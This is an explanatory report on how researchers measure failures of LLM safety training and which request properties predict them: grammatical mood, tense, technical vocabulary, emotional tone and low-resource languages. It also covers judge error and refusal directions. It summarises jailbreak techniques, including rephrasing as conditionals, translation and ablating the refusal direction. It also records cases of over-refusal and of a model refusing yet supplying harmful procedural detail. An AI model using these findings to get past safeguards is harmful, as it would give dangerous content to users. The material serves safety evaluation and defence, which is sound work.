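# Which properties of a harmful request predict that safety training will fail on it

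## What counts as a failure of safety training, and how is it measured?

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. A model that has learned from much of the public internet can explain fraud about as readily as baking, so developers use safety training to teach it to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones. This training works most of the time, but it works better on some requests than on others, and researchers have looked for properties of a request, such as its wording, language or subject, that are associated with failure. If such properties predict failure well, developers can focus testing and new training data on the requests most likely to get through. Identifying these properties requires counting failures, which is difficult.

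### How a model learns to refuse

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, teaches a model to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Developers then fine-tune the model. In supervised fine-tuning, they show it example conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a refusal, and adjust its parameters to make similar replies more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. The scores can come from a second model trained to predict which of two replies people prefer, or from a model that checks replies against written rules. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, trains its models to follow a written document that it calls a constitution.

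Neither method can cover every request the model should refuse, because users can phrase the same request in endless ways and in hundreds of languages. The model has to generalise its refusals from a finite set of examples, and it can do so too narrowly and too widely at once. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, tested Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role play. The model resisted every role-play attack they tried, but it also refused a harmless control question under the same role play. For each of 32 harmful prompts, at least one other kind of attack succeeded.

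Trained refusals are only one layer of protection in a commercial product. OpenAI says it combines them with separate classifiers that screen for misuse and later detection of abuse. A model may therefore answer a harmful request without the answer reaching the user. This report covers only failures of the model itself.

### Failure rates, over-refusal and jailbreaks

A refusal failure occurs when a model answers a harmful request with harmful content instead of declining. The failure rate is the share of harmful requests in a set that produce this result. Over-refusal is the opposite error, in which the model declines a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. The two rates should be reported together, since a model that refused every request would have a failure rate of zero but be useless.

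Recent models do well on both counts when the user states the request directly, without disguising it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. With no system prompt (the standing instructions, unseen by the user, that a product places before the conversation), the model gave a harmless response to 94.67% of them, a failure rate of 5.33%. With the system prompt of Anthropic's own chat site, it gave a harmless response to 99.53%, a failure rate of 0.47%. The failure rate was thus more than ten times higher without the system prompt. Over-refusal on harmless but sensitive requests was 0% without the system prompt and 0.34% with it.

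A jailbreak is a prompt built to get an answer that the model would normally refuse. Wei and colleagues define it as a modified version of an original prompt, so a model's responses to the two versions can be compared directly. When they sent their 32 prompts unmodified, GPT-4 gave an on-topic answer 3% of the time and Claude v1.3 never did. Plain and jailbroken failure rates measure different things, and the consortium MLCommons has built a benchmark based on the gap between them. Jailbreak failure rates also change quickly from one model to the next. On OpenAI's own jailbreak tests for cybersecurity, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

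The measured failure rate also depends on how many times each request is sent. Models usually generate text partly at random, so the same request can get a harmful answer on one try but not on the next. If a request gets a harmful answer 1% of the time, a user who sends it 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one, assuming the attempts are independent. A study that counts a request as a failure if any of several attempts gets a harmful answer will report a far higher rate than one that counts single attempts, even for the same model.

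### "Did not refuse" is not "gave harmful content"

The simplest way to detect a refusal is to search the reply for stock phrases of apology, but this is a poor measure of harm. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) measured how often responses that weren't refusals actually complied. She took 100 harmful requests that models refused when asked plainly, put each through nine published types of jailbreak, and collected 900 responses from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. A reference judge sorted the responses into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. It labelled 52.0% of them as something other than refusals but only 16.9% as compliance, so about two thirds of the apparent failures contained no harmful answer.

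Some of the difference comes from replies that drift into a story or a general overview, and some comes from the model not understanding the request. When the jailbreak encoded or obfuscated the request, the judge counted 99 of 100 responses as non-refusals and none as compliance. A similar problem arises in languages the model supports poorly. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), a judge labelled Llama 3 8B's replies in ten languages as safe, unsafe or invalid. English had no invalid replies. Javanese had 33 unsafe and 139 invalid replies, so counting every reply not labelled safe as a failure would give 172 failures instead of 33. Some apparent failures of safety training in such languages may occur because the model doesn't know the language well.

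A model can also refuse a request and still provide harmful detail. Anthropic describes cases in which Claude Fable 5.1 refused the explicit request but then gave related procedural detail, such as declining to name a drug dose and then describing how to inject more safely. A search for apologies would pass these replies. Anthropic's graders, who apply a deliberately strict standard, flagged many of them, including some that discouraged drug use. Developers also increasingly want models to do something other than flatly refuse. OpenAI's aims for GPT-6 Astra include "safely completing unsafe requests", which means engaging with the user while leaving out the harm. Defining failure by harmful content, rather than by the absence of a refusal, allows such replies to count as safe.

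Researchers must also decide how harmful a reply has to be to count as a failure. For *Jailbroken*, Wei and colleagues labelled replies by whether they were on topic, regardless of accuracy. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses a five-level scale, from explicit refusal to full compliance, and counts partial compliance with heavy caveats (level three) as harmful. Its raters judged willingness to comply, so instructions that would fail in practice could still score as harmful. Such failure rates are better evidence of how often models comply than of how much real-world danger their answers pose.

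### Judges and their errors

Researchers seldom have the money to read every response, so most of them use a judge, usually another language model, to label each one as harmful or not. A judge can err in two ways. It can miss a harmful response, or it can raise a false alarm over a harmless one. If p is the true failure rate, then:

observed rate = p × (1 − missed share) + (1 − p) × (false-alarm share)

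The missed share is the fraction of harmful responses that the judge passes, and the false-alarm share is the fraction of harmless responses that it flags. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this the "classical misclassification relationship", which has long been familiar in medical testing.

Suppose that 5% of requests truly fail, and that the judge misses 20% of harmful responses and flags 10% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 responses, 50 are harmful and the judge catches 40. It also flags 95 of the 950 harmless ones. The observed rate is 13.5%, and most of the "failures" in it are mistakes. Other invented cases show what happens to comparisons:

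| Requests | True failure rate | Missed share | False-alarm share | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 5% | 20% | 10% | 13.5% |
| Requests that fail twice as often | 10% | 20% | 10% | 17.0% |
| Requests whose replies confuse the judge | 5% | 20% | 20% | 23.0% |
| Requests that mostly fail | 60% | 20% | 10% | 52.0% |

A true doubling of the failure rate appears as a rise of only about a quarter. Worse, requests whose replies confuse the judge appear much riskier even when their true failure rate is no higher. If those replies were all in one language, a researcher would wrongly conclude that the language predicts failure.

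*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overstates low failure rates and understates high ones. With the error shares of the ordinary requests above, the crossover is at a true failure rate of one third. For the best current models on plain requests, the risk is clearly overstatement. If the true failure rate were 0.5%, a judge that caught every failure and wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless replies would still report about 1.5%.

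Solving the formula for p gives a correction:

p = (observed rate − false-alarm share) / (1 − missed share − false-alarm share)

In the first example this is (0.135 − 0.10) / 0.70, which recovers 5%. The two error shares must come from a hand-labelled sample, and Lee and colleagues give a method for including that sample's uncertainty in the final figure. The correction is unreliable when the judge is poor, because the denominator is then close to zero. It is even less reliable when a researcher applies one pair of error shares to groups for which the judge's true error shares differ. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models' accuracy on exam questions and found a case where the shared correction reversed the sign of the difference, with apparent confidence. The same algebra applies to harmful requests grouped by language or topic.

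*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that LLM judges are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better with explicit content such as violence. So a comparison between subjects needs hand-labelled samples from each one.

It is less clear how large the errors are in practice. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled 6,642 responses that a first judge had flagged as harmful. They agreed with the judge on only 1,437, or 22% (the paper appears to have swapped the percentages for agreement and disagreement). Other judges did little better than chance at telling the two groups apart, and in one comparison the jailbreak that looked strongest became the weakest after correction for false alarms. The test is hard by design because it leaves out the easy refusals that make up most responses. It also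 cannot show how many harmful responses the first judge missed.

Bin Safi's results point in the opposite direction. Eight judges given the same 900 responses and the same instructions labelled between 1.0% and 24.8% of the responses as compliant. Three small judges tended to label harmful answers "evasive", especially when the answers were framed as fiction or history. One of these judges labelled none of 900 responses from a second model as compliant, yet it agreed with the reference judge 78.0% of the time because both identified the many clear refusals. High overall agreement is therefore poor evidence that a judge can find failures. Human labellers put compliance at 27.1% in a sample of the Qwen responses, compared with 16.5% for the reference judge on the same sample.

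Some checks of model judges give better results. In the multilingual distillation study, people marked 136 of 300 responses unsafe and the model judge marked 150. But *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, reports that two recent judges differed by about 30% on the failure rates of the same two models. Small differences between failure rates from different papers mean very little unless the papers share a judge.

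### Two explanations from 2023

*Jailbroken* proposed two reasons why safety training fails, and later work still starts from them. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. The conflict is built into the training, since the reinforcement learning behind early OpenAI chat models penalised drifting too far from the pretrained model. Wei and colleagues tested the idea with jailbreaks in which refusing would conflict with the other objectives. When they changed the key instruction to a neutral or opposite one, the jailbreaks largely stopped working, as expected if competing objectives were the cause.

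The second is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand and answer some requests that resemble nothing it has learned to refuse. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow instructions in a certain text encoding, so it did not have this weakness there. GPT-4 could follow them, and it refused harmful requests less reliably in that encoding than in plain text.

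The explanations lead to different expectations about which properties matter:

- Competing objectives predicts more failures when the wording strengthens the pull toward helping: firm instructions about the form of the answer, a stated educational or research purpose, or a dual-use request, whose answer serves legitimate as well as harmful ends.
- Mismatched generalisation predicts more failures in languages, formats and subjects that are rare in the safety data, and more generally as a request gets further from the examples in it. The effect should fade once the request is so unusual that the model can no longer answer it, which is where the gibberish and invalid replies come in.

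Neither says much about specificity. A detailed request may be more obviously harmful, or it may look more like an ordinary technical question.

Mismatched generalisation and competing objectives also call for different remedies. More safety data in the neglected areas should help with mismatched generalisation, but Wei and colleagues argue that competing objectives come from what training optimises, so more data or a larger model will not remove them. The two are hard to tell apart from failure rates alone. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) classifies a claimed educational purpose as a case of competing objectives, but such claims might also be scarce in the safety data. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their confirmation is indirect, because they could not see the training data or the internals of the commercial models they tested. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy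 of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats the pair as a prominent hypothesis about something poorly understood, which seems right.

### Log-odds and odds ratios

To find out how much each property contributes, researchers commonly use logistic regression, a statistical method for outcomes that either happen or don't. It works with odds. If the chance of failure is p, the odds are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. A chance of 50% has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0; smaller chances have negative log-odds. Probabilities have to stay between 0 and 1, but log-odds can take any value, so effects can be added on that scale without producing an impossible result:

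log-odds of failure = baseline + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x describes a property of the request, for instance 1 if the request states a research purpose and 0 if not. Each b is a coefficient, the amount the property adds to the log-odds when the other listed properties stay the same.

In an invented example, the baseline log-odds of failure are −3, so the odds are e⁻³, or about 0.05, and the chance of failure is 4.7%. A property with a coefficient of 1.5 raises the log-odds to −1.5, which is a chance of 18.2%. The odds grow by a factor of e¹·⁵, or about 4.5, which is the odds ratio. The chance itself grows by a factor of 3.8, though the odds ratio is easy to misread as "4.5 times as likely". From a baseline of 50%, the same coefficient would raise the chance only to 82%. A developer therefore needs the baseline as well as the odds ratio to estimate how many failures to expect.

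Judge errors also change the coefficients. If the judge misses 20% of harmful responses and flags 10% of harmless ones, the two chances of 4.7% and 18.2% would be measured as 13.3% and 22.8%. A regression on those labels would give a coefficient of about 0.65 instead of 1.5, which lowers the odds ratio from 4.5 to 1.9. A noisy judge can therefore make a property look unimportant. More elaborate methods, such as mixed-effects models and item response theory, use the same log-odds scale but let the baseline vary between models or requests.

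### Harmfulness scores and the refusal direction

The properties so far are visible in the request, but another kind of predictor comes from inside the model. As a model processes a prompt, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each word fragment. Researchers can record these before the model starts its reply.

To turn a model's activations into a harmfulness score, researchers usually run a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones through the model, average each set's activations at a chosen layer and position, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The difference is a direction in activation space. A new prompt's score is the projection of its activations onto that direction, which measures how far along it they lie.

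Suppose each prompt has only two activations, and the average is (4, 2) for harmful prompts and (1, −2) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). The harmful average then scores 4 and the harmless average −1. A new prompt with activations (3, 0) scores 1.8, slightly nearer the harmful side. The arithmetic is the same in real models, which use thousands of activations.

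In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024) built such a direction for Vicuna 13B, an open model. They paired each harmful question with a harmless rewrite that kept most of its words, so that the difference would reflect harm more than vocabulary. They scored prompts by cosine similarity with this direction, which is the projection of the activations divided by their length. Plain harmful questions averaged 0.55, and the same questions inside successful jailbreaks scored markedly lower.

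Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used almost the same subtraction for a different purpose. They calculated many candidate directions and kept the one that best controlled whether the model refused. In 13 open models, removing this refusal direction from the activations made them answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Because the harmful prompts were mostly the ones the models refused, the subtraction alone could not show whether the direction represented harm or refusal.

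*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a 2025 paper, offers evidence that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations group by whether the request is harmful. At the end of the whole prompt, after the formatting markers that close the user's turn, they group by whether the model is about to refuse. The researchers also asked models whether a harmless instruction could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". A reader commenting on the researchers' online summary pointed out a weakness in this test, which is that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. The researchers replied that their refusal direction may capture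 a fairly shallow tendency to produce refusal words.

If the distinction holds, a model can fail on a request in at least two ways. It may not register the request as harmful, or it may register the harm and answer anyway. *HARC* (2026) reports that different classes of jailbreak weaken either the harm signal or the refusal signal before the reply begins, and that the directions for both can be found in all five model families tested. The refusal direction may not account for every refusal, though. When a replication in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) removed it, refusals of harmful requests fell from 68% to 20% but did not disappear.

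## Does the wording of a request predict failure?

Rephrasing a harmful request can change whether a model refuses it, so refusal depends on more than the request's meaning. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that putting a harmful request in the past tense was often enough to stop a model from refusing it (*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, 2024). Addepalli, Yerram and Suggala found that models could fail on natural-sounding prompts close in meaning to ones they refused, even when nobody had designed those prompts as jailbreaks (*Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, 2024). Later work has tried to establish which aspects of wording matter, how much, and why.

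### Eight grammatical forms

Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*, tested grammar on its own. They started with 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark, all phrased as commands. A language model then rewrote each request in seven other forms, and the researchers checked samples of each. Four were questions, in the present tense, past tense, future tense and passive voice. The others were an indirect statement, a hypothetical conditional, and a nominalised form, which replaces the main verb with an abstract noun. The earlier past-tense study had turned commands into questions and changed the tense at the same time. Testing questions in different tenses let the researchers separate the two effects, and they found that both raised the failure rate.

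The researchers sent every version ten times to each of 16 open-weight models from eight families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. A request counted as a failure if at least one of the ten replies complied and contained harmful content. The conditional form had the highest failure rate in every model. The gap between its failure rate and the imperative's ranged from 15 percentage points in Tulu-3 70B to 71 points in Apertus 8B. Larger models were not reliably safer, and in three of the eight families the gap was wider in the larger model.

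Judge errors probably don't explain the gap. The judge, a model called WildGuard, matched human labels on about 92% of 120 responses. In nine of the ten disagreements, the human labeled the response as compliance and WildGuard labeled it as a refusal, so the reported compliance rates are more likely to be too low than too high.

### How the counting enlarges the effect

The gaps of 15 to 71 points are still much larger than the difference a user would see on a single try. Suppose a request fails 1% of the time as a command and 10% of the time in another form, a gap of 9 points. Over ten independent tries, the chance of at least one failure is 9.6% (1 − 0.99¹⁰) for the command and 65.1% (1 − 0.90¹⁰) for the other form. The gap grows to more than 55 points, though the model has not changed. On the log-odds scale, it grows only from 2.4 to 2.9, which is one reason to prefer that scale when comparing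 studies that allow different numbers of tries.

Sampling many replies to the same request can produce failures without any rewording. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B in their original wording. In the main benchmark, their stricter judge found no failures on these requests. When they asked for 100 replies to each request, the same judge found at least one failure for half of them. Some of those may be false alarms, since the judge had 100 chances per request to make a mistake.

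Reporting the worst of seven forms also gives a larger number than reporting a typical one. *Mood Matters* contains enough detail on one model, Gemma-2 2B, to separate this effect from that of allowing ten tries. With a single reply per request, generated without randomness, the model answered none of the 100 harmful commands. It answered between 2 and 24 of the requests in each of the other forms, about 14 on average. The gap between the worst form and commands was therefore 24 points with one try, and it grew to 60 points with ten. A typical rewording on a single try had less than a quarter of that 60-point effect.

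Choosing the worst of seven forms can also make noise look like a finding, because one form is likely to come out high by chance. That isn't a serious problem here, since the same form was worst in all 16 models and choosing it in advance would have given the same gaps.

### What happens inside the model

Klerings and colleagues tested whether models fail to detect the harm in a reworded request or detect it and answer anyway. They built a version of the harmfulness score from commands alone. It distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones with about 70% accuracy in every grammatical form, while failure rates varied widely across forms.

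This suggests that the models recognise harm about equally well however the user phrases the request. But the test could miss a modest loss of recognition in one form, because guessing would be right half the time and the harmless prompts were deliberately written to resemble the harmful ones.

The next step was to find what else feeds into the decision to refuse. For this the researchers turned to Gemma-2 2B, for which other researchers had already trained sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activations down into a large dictionary of directions, called features, of which only a few are active for any given text. Another language model labels each feature according to the text that activates it. The search had three stages:

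1. The researchers took harmful conditional requests that the model had answered. For each feature in the first five layers, they calculated how much strengthening it would raise the refusal signal, the projection of later activations onto the refusal direction. If d is the feature's direction and ∇R is the gradient of the refusal signal R, the estimated effect is the dot product d · ∇R.
2. They compared each feature's average activation on commands and on conditional sentences from separate collections of text, and discarded features that showed no difference. They kept the 50 features in each layer that were more active on commands and had the largest estimated effects.
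3. They read the labels of the remaining features and chose those that seemed to concern grammar or phrasing.

The most effective feature was labeled "imperative forms of verbs and expressions related to actions or commands". Amplifying it turned every harmful answer to a non-imperative request into a refusal. Amplifying randomly chosen features by the same amount produced a refusal only 18% of the time, so disturbing the model doesn't fully explain the result. Amplifying the imperative feature also made the model refuse between 49% and 66% of the harmless lookalikes it had previously answered, depending on the form.

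Suppressing the feature had a much weaker effect. When the model had refused a harmful command, suppression led to a harmless reply in 23% of cases and a harmful one in only 8%. Comparable features in Qwen-2.5 7B and Llama-3.1 8B also restored refusals almost every time. Suppressing them produced harmful answers in 23% of cases for Qwen and 3% for Llama.

Klerings and colleagues describe refusal as a "soft AND-gate". A strict AND gate switches on only when both inputs are on. In the soft version, harmful meaning and imperative form both push the model towards refusing, and it refuses when their combined push passes a threshold. Amplifying the imperative signal therefore increases refusal most for requests that are already close to the threshold because they are harmful. Removing that signal often changes nothing, because harmful meaning can be enough by itself. A command with no hint of harm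 stays well below the threshold, and three models refused at most 1% of 60 everyday commands.

"Soft" is the right word, because Gemma-2 2B still refused at least 76 of the 100 harmful requests on a single try in every non-imperative form. This contradicts the paper's conclusion, which suggests that imperative syntax is necessary for refusal. An additive model on the log-odds scale, with one term for harm and one for grammatical form, would describe the results reasonably well.

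Wording seems to move the threshold for refusing more than it affects the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If so, the wording that gets the most harmful requests refused should also cause the most over-refusal, and to a large extent it does. When requests were phrased as commands, Gemma-2 2B refused all of the harmful ones and 25% of the harmless lookalikes. When they were phrased as conditionals, it refused 76% of the harmful ones and 8% of the harmless ones. Consistent with this, *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) found that models refused some harmless prompts while answering paraphrases with the same meaning.

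It is less certain that the feature represents grammar. Other features that restored refusals had labels about "how to" phrases, obligation, or requests for information, and those in the larger models concerned instructions and guidance. These features may track how clearly the user is asking for practical help. Hypothetical or abstract phrasing makes the user's purpose less clear, so the rewritten requests may differ slightly in meaning from the originals. The harmful answers are still failures, but the models may be responding partly to the user's apparent purpose and not only to syntax.

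### Does the training data cause it?

Klerings and colleagues suspected that models see too many commands during post-training, the stages after pretraining that include safety training. They examined the published post-training data of three model families, Olmo-3, Apertus and Tulu-3, and classified the last sentence of each English prompt as a command or a question. Commands made up 81% to 87% of the prompts in Olmo-3's three training stages, 59% and 81% in Apertus's two, and 60% to 82% in Tulu-3's three. In every stage, 96% to 97% of the prompts were in the active voice.

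They then trained three versions of the Llama-3.1 8B base model, which has had only pretraining. Each version was trained on a tenth of Tulu-3's fine-tuning data. One had no safety examples, one had them only as commands, and one had them in a mixture of grammatical forms. In the last two, safety examples made up 1% of the data instead of the original 10%, to limit over-refusal. As before, a request counts as a failure in the rates below if any of ten tries gets a harmful reply.

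| Form of the test request | No safety examples | Commands only | Mixed forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperative | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Indirect statement | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Conditional | 90% | 85% | 8% |
| Nominalised | 68% | 56% | 10% |
| Present-tense question | 69% | 38% | 10% |
| Past-tense question | 86% | 58% | 10% |
| Future-tense question | 76% | 40% | 11% |
| Passive question | 76% | 49% | 13% |

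Safety examples written as commands eliminated failures on commands but hardly helped with conditionals. The mixture cut the failure rate on conditionals from 85% to 8%, and the average over all eight forms from about 41% to 12%. The model's general knowledge score fell by less than one point, while its scores on instruction following, mathematics and common sense barely changed or rose slightly.

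However, the mixture raised failures on commands, the most ordinary way to make a request, from 0% to 23%. Failures on the form that had been worst fell from 85% to 8%, but the highest failure rate in any form fell only to 23%. The researchers suggest that the mixture left fewer safety examples in the imperative, while the rest of the data still trained the model to follow commands. A larger safety set might avoid this trade-off, but they didn't test one. The capability tests also wouldn't detect an increase in over-refusal.

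Other studies support the idea that safety training works best on requests worded like those in the training data. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) found that models trained to refuse harmful questions complied with harmful instructions more often than those trained to refuse such instructions. *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on prompts in a particular style made it more vulnerable to jailbreaks in that style. Adding a small amount of safety data in the same style reduced the risk.

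The reason existing models have this particular weakness is less clear. The harmless commands that dominate post-training should teach a model to obey commands, which is how the researchers explain the 23%. But in discussing the Olmo-3 and Tulu-3 data, whose safety examples have a better balance of commands and questions, they blame the same surplus of commands for making refusal depend on the imperative. The surplus can't easily explain both. Even the version with no safety examples had a large gap, failing on 38% of commands and 90% of conditionals. Perhaps the pretraining text already contained chatbots refusing commands. The retraining experiment shows that developers can greatly reduce the weakness by changing the safety data, but it doesn't show that unbalanced safety data created the weakness.

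The experiment also used the same forms, written by the same language model, for training and testing, so it doesn't show whether training on eight forms would protect a model against a ninth. General methods for strengthening refusals don't seem to be a substitute for training on varied forms. One such method, which trains models to recover after they have begun a harmful answer, narrowed the gap in Gemma-2 9B only from 25 points to 19.

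Independent evidence suggests that models learn to rely on sentence patterns. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on facts, always writing each kind of fact in its own grammatical pattern. The 7-billion-parameter model was 92% accurate when the pattern matched the kind of fact, and 51% accurate when the researchers used a pattern from another kind. It was still 90% accurate when they kept the right pattern but replaced key words with their opposites, so it had learned to respond to the pattern even when the sentence no longer made sense.

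Shaib and colleagues then tested refusals on 1,000 harmful requests. They added a sentence pattern from a set of reasoning exercises that contained no refusals, and the model's refusal rate fell from 40% to 2.5% in the most extreme case. But patterns from mathematics exercises raised the refusal rate in eight of the ten variations they tried, so an unfamiliar pattern doesn't always weaken refusal. Refusal rates also don't show how much harmful content the model gave.

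### Alarming words, jargon and tone

A model might also refuse a request because it contains words such as "kill" or "bomb", whatever the user wants. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) tested the effects of harmful content and trigger words on refusal in a pre-registered two-by-two experiment on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Harmful content predicted refusal more strongly than trigger words did, with log-odds coefficients of 5.12 and 2.20. The model refused every harmful prompt, so trigger words made a difference only on harmless ones.

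Larger models give similar results. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) replaced alarming words in harmful prompts that Qwen3.5 models had refused. Explicit refusals fell by 16 to 20 percentage points in the two smallest models and by 8 points in the largest, which has 27 billion parameters. But the share of harmful responses fell slightly in the smallest model, rose by less than half a point in the two largest, and rose by less than 3 points in the rest. Many of the replies that stopped being refusals must therefore have been safe in some other way. This suggests that alarming words predict outright refusals fairly well but harmful responses poorly. On a second set of prompts, refusals fell by at least as much in the larger models as in the smaller ones, so the apparent benefit of size may depend on the prompts.

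In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of styles. They wrote 440 unsafe instructions covering 44 topics, rephrased each in 20 ways, and collected one reply per request from eight models. The failure rate for the original instructions ranged from 16% to 68%. The table shows how that rate changed under the six rephrasings that altered style, and omits those that used translation, encoding or persuasion.

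| Change of style | Change in failure rate, in points | Models with more failures |
|---|---|---|
| Question instead of command | −13 to +2 | 2 of 8 |
| Slang | −11 to +12 | 4 of 8 |
| Uncommon dialect | −4 to +14 | 5 of 8 |
| Technical terms | +8 to +19 | 8 of 8 |
| Role play | −4 to +30 | 6 of 8 |
| Misspellings | −2 to +12 | 6 of 8 |

Only technical vocabulary raised the failure rate in every model. The increase was 8 to 19 points, which is substantial for a single reply, while changes of a point or two could easily be chance with 440 requests. Technical terms may be rare in safety data, make a request look like professional work, or replace more alarming everyday words. The benchmark can't separate these explanations.

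The result for questions is harder to reconcile with *Mood Matters*, in which Klerings and colleagues found that questions were riskier than commands. In *SORRY-Bench*, six of the eight models failed slightly less often on questions. The studies used different models, requests and judges, and Klerings and colleagues allowed ten tries. Models also already answered many of the *SORRY-Bench* requests when they were phrased as commands, such as requests for legal advice, which left less room for questions to raise the failure rate. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many conclusions drawn from comparing success rates are flawed in this way, because the rates measure different things. These results don't justify using one fixed coefficient for "phrased as a question" across all models.

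Emotional tone can matter too. In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) rewrote harmful prompts in 11 styles, including fearful and curious ones, and tested them on 16 open and closed models. The largest increase in the failure rate was 57 points. As with the figure from *Mood Matters*, a typical style would have a smaller effect. Failures fell greatly when a second model removed the emotional cues from the prompt before the main model received it, which suggests that the tone was responsible.

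### How much applies to frontier models?

Most of this evidence, and all of the evidence about causes, comes from small open models. Researchers can inspect and retrain these models, but the models' developers may put less work into safety training than the leading companies do. The only closed models in *SORRY-Bench*'s tests of style were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which are now old.

In the largest recent test of frontier models, *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) found that 31 models failed on 3.84% of direct requests and about 55% of versions in literary and scholarly styles. This shows that a low failure rate on plain requests doesn't guarantee a low rate on disguised ones. But the rewriting also hid the harmful goal inside another task, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of wording or measure how often the same models would fail if a user changed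 only the grammatical form of a request. Measuring that would take a test like the one in *Mood Matters* on current frontier models, with failure rates for a single try and for every form as well as the worst one.

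## Does the language of a request predict failure?

Translation replaces every word of a request while keeping most of its meaning, so it tests refusal more severely than rephrasing does. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach found that GPT-4 complied much more often with harmful requests translated into low-resource languages, which have little text in the training data. Around the same time, Deng, Zhang and colleagues found that unsafe answers became more common as a language's resources decreased. Both studies looked only at replies, but researchers have since looked inside models to find out whether the models fail to detect the harm in these languages or detect it and answer anyway.

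### Refusal rates in 23 languages

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three open models in 23 languages, which they grouped by share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The ten high-resource languages each had more than 1% of the archive, and the seven medium-resource languages had 0.1% to 1%. The six low-resource languages, with less than 0.1% each, were Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Swahili and Yoruba. Each model replied once, without randomness, to the same 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in every language. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each reply was a refusal.

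| Model | Harmful requests refused: high-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource | Odds ratio for failure, low vs high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 14.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 10.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 7.3 |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% | 9.3 |

If every non-refusal counts as a failure, the average failure rate rises from 12.1% in high-resource languages to 56.1% in low-resource ones. The odds of failure are 0.138 (0.121 / 0.879) and 1.278 (0.561 / 0.439), so the odds ratio is about 9.3, or 2.2 on the log-odds scale. This is a large effect for a single reply per request. The average increase is 44 percentage points, whereas the worst change of style in *SORRY-Bench* added 30 points to one model's failure rate.

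Most of the increase comes between medium- and low-resource languages, where the odds ratio is 4.8, compared with 1.9 between high- and medium-resource languages.

The choice of model matters about as much as the language. Gemma refused 86.2% of harmful requests in Swahili, while Qwen, which is made by the Chinese company Alibaba, refused 81.3% in Chinese. The models also differ in which languages they handle worst. In Amharic, Qwen refused only 4.4% of harmful requests and Llama 9.8%, but Gemma refused 72.7%. Gemma's lowest refusal rate was 54.9%, in Burmese.

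### Missed harm or ignored harm?

Aziz and colleagues argue that in low-resource languages, models more often detect the harm in a request without acting on it than miss it. Some earlier researchers thought that models miss the harm because they understand these languages less well.

A harmfulness score built from the ten high-resource languages also separated harmful requests from harmless ones in the others, which suggests that the models can detect at least some harm in low-resource languages. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request outscored a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The score worked well even in several languages in which the model seldom refused.

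The level of the scores changed. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model refuses when the score passes 3. In English, harmful requests score about 5 and harmless ones about 1. In Khmer, they score about 2.5 and 0. The two groups are still easy to tell apart, but the harmful requests no longer score high enough to trigger refusal. The actual scores of harmful requests shifted downward in this way in all three models.

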